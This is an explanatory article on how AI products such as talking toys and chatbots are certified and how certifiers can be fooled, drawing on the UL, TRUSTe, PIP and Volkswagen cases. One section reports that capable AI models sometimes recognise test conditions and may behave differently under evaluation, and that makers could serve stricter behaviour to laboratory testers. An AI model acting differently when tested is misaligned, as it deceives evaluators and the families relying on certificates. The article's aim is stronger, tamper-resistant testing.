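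Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit may lose their independence, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Meanwhile, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board has done for the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including UL Solutions, so they know the work well but could also gain from the plan.

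A toy company could use an audit of this kind to learn whether its supplier is careful, but the audit would not examine the finished toy. It might not cover the supplier either, because the proposal concerns models no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a cheap toy may run on something older.

### Marks already on sale

UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark on many American appliances, now certifies AI products. The company wrote the criteria, known as UL 3115, itself because no established UL standard covered the technology (UL Solutions, 2025). In March, it announced the first two certificates, for an energy management system and a smart-building platform, which are very different from a toy or a health chatbot (UL Solutions, 2026).

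According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, staff assess the product and its user interface, then review the maker's quality and risk management and its evidence from design and testing. Much of this means reading the maker's evidence. UL Solutions also sells advice on developing AI, so it could judge a product that it helped to improve. It says it cannot offer consultancy to customers whose medical devices it certifies for the European market, and the same restriction would make sense for AI.

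IEEE, a large professional organisation for engineers, offers a mark called CertifAIEd, based on an assessment of transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It also has a certification programme for AI products that children use. IEEE (2026) bases that programme on one standard for age-appropriate design and another on ethics, and says the programme turns children's rights and needs into practical design decisions. In November a Chicago firm that rates how companies govern AI launched its own seal, announced in AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026).

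Most of these marks mainly cover how a company works. Good working methods probably make bad answers less likely. But a parent who sees a mark on a talking toy panda will assume that someone has tested it with many questions, and none of these schemes publicly promises that.

### What Amazon and Walmart require

Retailers can act faster than legislators because they can stop selling a product. According to a March letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a search for "AI toys" on Amazon gave more than 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew toys in November that PIRG had flagged. By early December, Amazon was also removing AI toys from every brand it had not approved.

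Giella reports that, according to Fairplay, Amazon removed toys from eight brands: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. These toys had performed very differently in tests. Alilo's bunny failed badly in both years of PIRG's tests, whereas Curio's rocket had refused most dangerous questions in 2025. Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few AI toys and eBay had not yet done the same.

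*Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports some general conditions that Amazon has set for approved brands. They must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and data. A lawyer can check most of these. The suitability condition would cover a toy telling a child where to find knives, but Amazon has not disclosed how it will judge suitability, who will do the testing or how many conversations the testers will hold.

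Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compared the new screening to what Amazon might reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. But a life jacket's maker knows beforehand what result it needs in a laboratory test of whether the jacket keeps a person afloat, while makers of AI toys currently have no such target.

Amazon already had a rule on toy testing. *Toy Sellers Alert* (Michelle_Amazon, 2025), a post on the company's forum for sellers, announced that from September 2025 all children's toys in Amazon's US and Canadian stores would need yearly "testing or document verification" from an approved body. The seller chooses the body, accepts its quote, and sends either samples or existing documents. The announcement does not mention AI. The rule was more than a year old when PIRG published its 2026 results, and it evidently did not keep the bunny off the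 site.

Sellers who replied to the post mostly objected to the cost, and some had a point, since they already held laboratory reports. One proposed a box that sellers could tick to mark a product as suitable for ages 14 and up, which would exempt both sellers and Amazon from the rule. That might be harmless for collectors' models, but it would be an easy way to avoid testing AI toys, many of which already had an age setting of 16 to 18 on Amazon.

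Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected toys marketed to children if they do not meet its certification requirements. Walmart did not specify in the statement which certificate it requires, and certificates cover different things. For example, Miko says its robot is "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified", but COPPA is the federal law on children's privacy online, and complying with it does not prevent a robot from making dangerous suggestions to a child, such as jumping off a roof.

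Amazon responded to a similar sudden danger in December 2015. After hoverboards had caught fire in people's homes, it removed many of them from sale and asked sellers to prove that the batteries and chargers met named standards. Those standards covered only the parts, but within months UL published one for the board's whole electrical system, and the CPSC told makers to meet it. Engineers could write that standard quickly because they already knew how to make a battery overheat in a laboratory, but nobody has an equivalent method for making an AI product's conversations go wrong.

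### Why the UL mark earned its reputation

UL was founded to reduce insurers' losses from fires. Insurers were worried about the electric lights at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, so they brought in a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money. If he passed a dangerous product and a building burned down, his funders had to pay for the damage.

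Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, so UL's success shows that a certifier can take money from manufacturers and still do useful work. Several things helped to keep it honest. Its standards set measurable limits, so a rival laboratory could check its results. Its inspectors visited factories without warning. Electrical inspectors, employers and large retailers all looked for a recognised mark, so losing it would have hurt a manufacturer badly. Nobody can say how many fires UL prevented, because wiring rules and materials improved over the same period.

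Most of this is missing for AI. The limits do not exist yet, and insurers may not want the role they once had. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments have yet to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes harm caused by a chatbot has no financial reason to pay for testing the chatbot.

A reliable certification mark can still appear on a product that was never certified. During the hoverboard fires, UL warned buyers that it had not certified any hoverboard, so any UL mark for a whole board was false. The problem persists, and in 2026 the CPSC took action over counterfeit marks and testing laboratories. A public register that buyers can search by model number helps if they use it.

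### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using ratings from a security firm that had checked hundreds of thousands of sites for spam and harmful downloads. He found that 5.4% of the certified sites and 2.5% of the uncertified ones were untrustworthy. The certified group was worse because the seal was easy to get and sites with something to hide had more reason to want it.

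The same thing could happen with toys. Suppose there are 1,000 AI toys on the market, 200 of them unsafe. Makers of unsafe toys are more eager to get a mark, so 80% of unsafe toys are submitted, compared with 40% of safe ones. The certifier passes 95% of the safe toys it reviews.

| | Lax certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe toys it passes | 60% | 5% |
| Unsafe toys with the mark | 96 of 160 that apply | 8 of 160 that apply |
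| Safe toys with the mark | 304 of 320 that apply | 304 of 320 that apply |
| Chance that a marked toy is unsafe | 24% | 2.6% |

A parent who picked a toy at random would get an unsafe one 20% of the time. Choosing a toy with the lax certifier's mark would raise that risk, while choosing one with the strict certifier's mark would cut it by almost nine tenths. Edelman's results suggest that strictness matters, because sites with a competing privacy seal that was harder to get were slightly more trustworthy than average.

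The lax certifier may also get more business. If both charge the same fee, a maker with a doubtful product will go to the certifier more likely to pass it. Careful makers have little reason to object, since most parents cannot tell the two marks apart.

TRUSTe promised to review the sites it certified every year. In 2014 it settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped this review more than 1,000 times.

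### Implants that passed on paper

A certifier can follow the rules and still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP paid to assess it, had reviewed the design documents and audited the quality system for years, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP staff hid the silicone before the auditors arrived.

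French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. Opening a few implants bought from a hospital and analysing the gel could have exposed it much earlier. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law then in force had not required notified bodies to examine devices or make unannounced visits unless they had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

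The EU has since tightened its rules by requiring notified bodies that audit a device maker's quality system to visit without warning at least once every five years and test samples. Any AI mark that depends on reviewing the maker's test records has the weakness that PIP exploited. For example, a toy company could hand over thousands of genuine, harmless transcripts from a version of the toy that it never sold.

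### Products that behave differently under test

Testing the product itself would have caught PIP, but Volkswagen found a way to cheat that kind of test. The official emissions test for cars followed a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars produced up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software before the US government made the deception public in 2015. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who had driven the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

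A dishonest maker of an AI toy would find it easier to cheat a laboratory test than Volkswagen did. The toy's answers come from a server the maker controls, so the maker could give stricter instructions to any toy connecting from a laboratory's address or from an account that asks about knives fifty times in a morning. The maker could also send the laboratory a carefully prepared sample.

With AI, the same thing can happen without anyone intending it, because capable models sometimes recognise a test. They may notice that a test conversation is tidier than a real one, or that the shop where they have to buy something stocks only two products. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has warned that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough on its own to hold developers to account. The warning concerns the most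 capable models, and it is unclear how much the problem affects the smaller models in many toys. But a health chatbot or shopping agent may well run on a model that can recognise a test.

### Making testers harder to fool

The best protection against a sample the maker has prepared for testing is to buy the product in a shop, as any customer would. Testers should then use it from an ordinary home connection, with a new account, and spread their questions over several weeks. For a chatbot or shopping agent, they can open accounts under ordinary names. Since the maker can change the software at any time, testers need to repeat these tests after launch.

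Such a check needs only a modest number of conversations. Suppose a toy gave dangerous answers in 1% of conversations in the laboratory, but the version on sale does so in 5%. If testers hold 200 conversations with the shop-bought toy and flag it when six or more include dangerous answers, they have about a 94% chance of catching the difference and less than a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a toy whose rate is still 1%.

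Buying the product in secret does not help if the model responds differently to questions that sound like a test. Testers can make their conversations more realistic by including interruptions, misspellings and long uneventful stretches. They can also compare their results with real use. If testers find dangerous answers in 1% of conversations about medicines and a privacy-protected sample of the company's logs shows 5%, the tests are missing problems that occur in real use, whatever the reason.

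None of this deals with the tester's wish to keep a paying customer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, shows how much that can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the economists made all these changes together, the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

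Amazon could copy this with little effort. Its toy sellers already pay an approved testing body, but each seller chooses which one. Amazon could collect the fees, assign the tester at random and pay a second tester to repeat a small share of the tests. Amazon would still have an interest in keeping popular toys on sale, so it should also publish the test requirements and the results.

Making certifiers liable for careless work would give them another reason to refuse a bad product. Suppose a certifier would lose a client worth $50,000 by refusing, and a wrong certificate has a 1% chance of being discovered. Damages would have to exceed $5 million for approving the product to lose the certifier more, on average, than refusing it. If secretly buying and rechecking certified products raised that chance to 20%, the threshold would fall to $250,000, so liability works much better when combined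 with such checks.

The certifier should be liable for negligence, such as skipping tests or ignoring complaints, but not for every harmful answer. If a certifier had to pay for every failure, even of an AI product that fails only once in 10,000 conversations, it would either refuse to certify such products or charge more than a small toy company could afford. Negligence would be easier to prove if the certificate stated the maximum failure rate and the number of tests behind it, because an injured family could have another laboratory repeat the tests.
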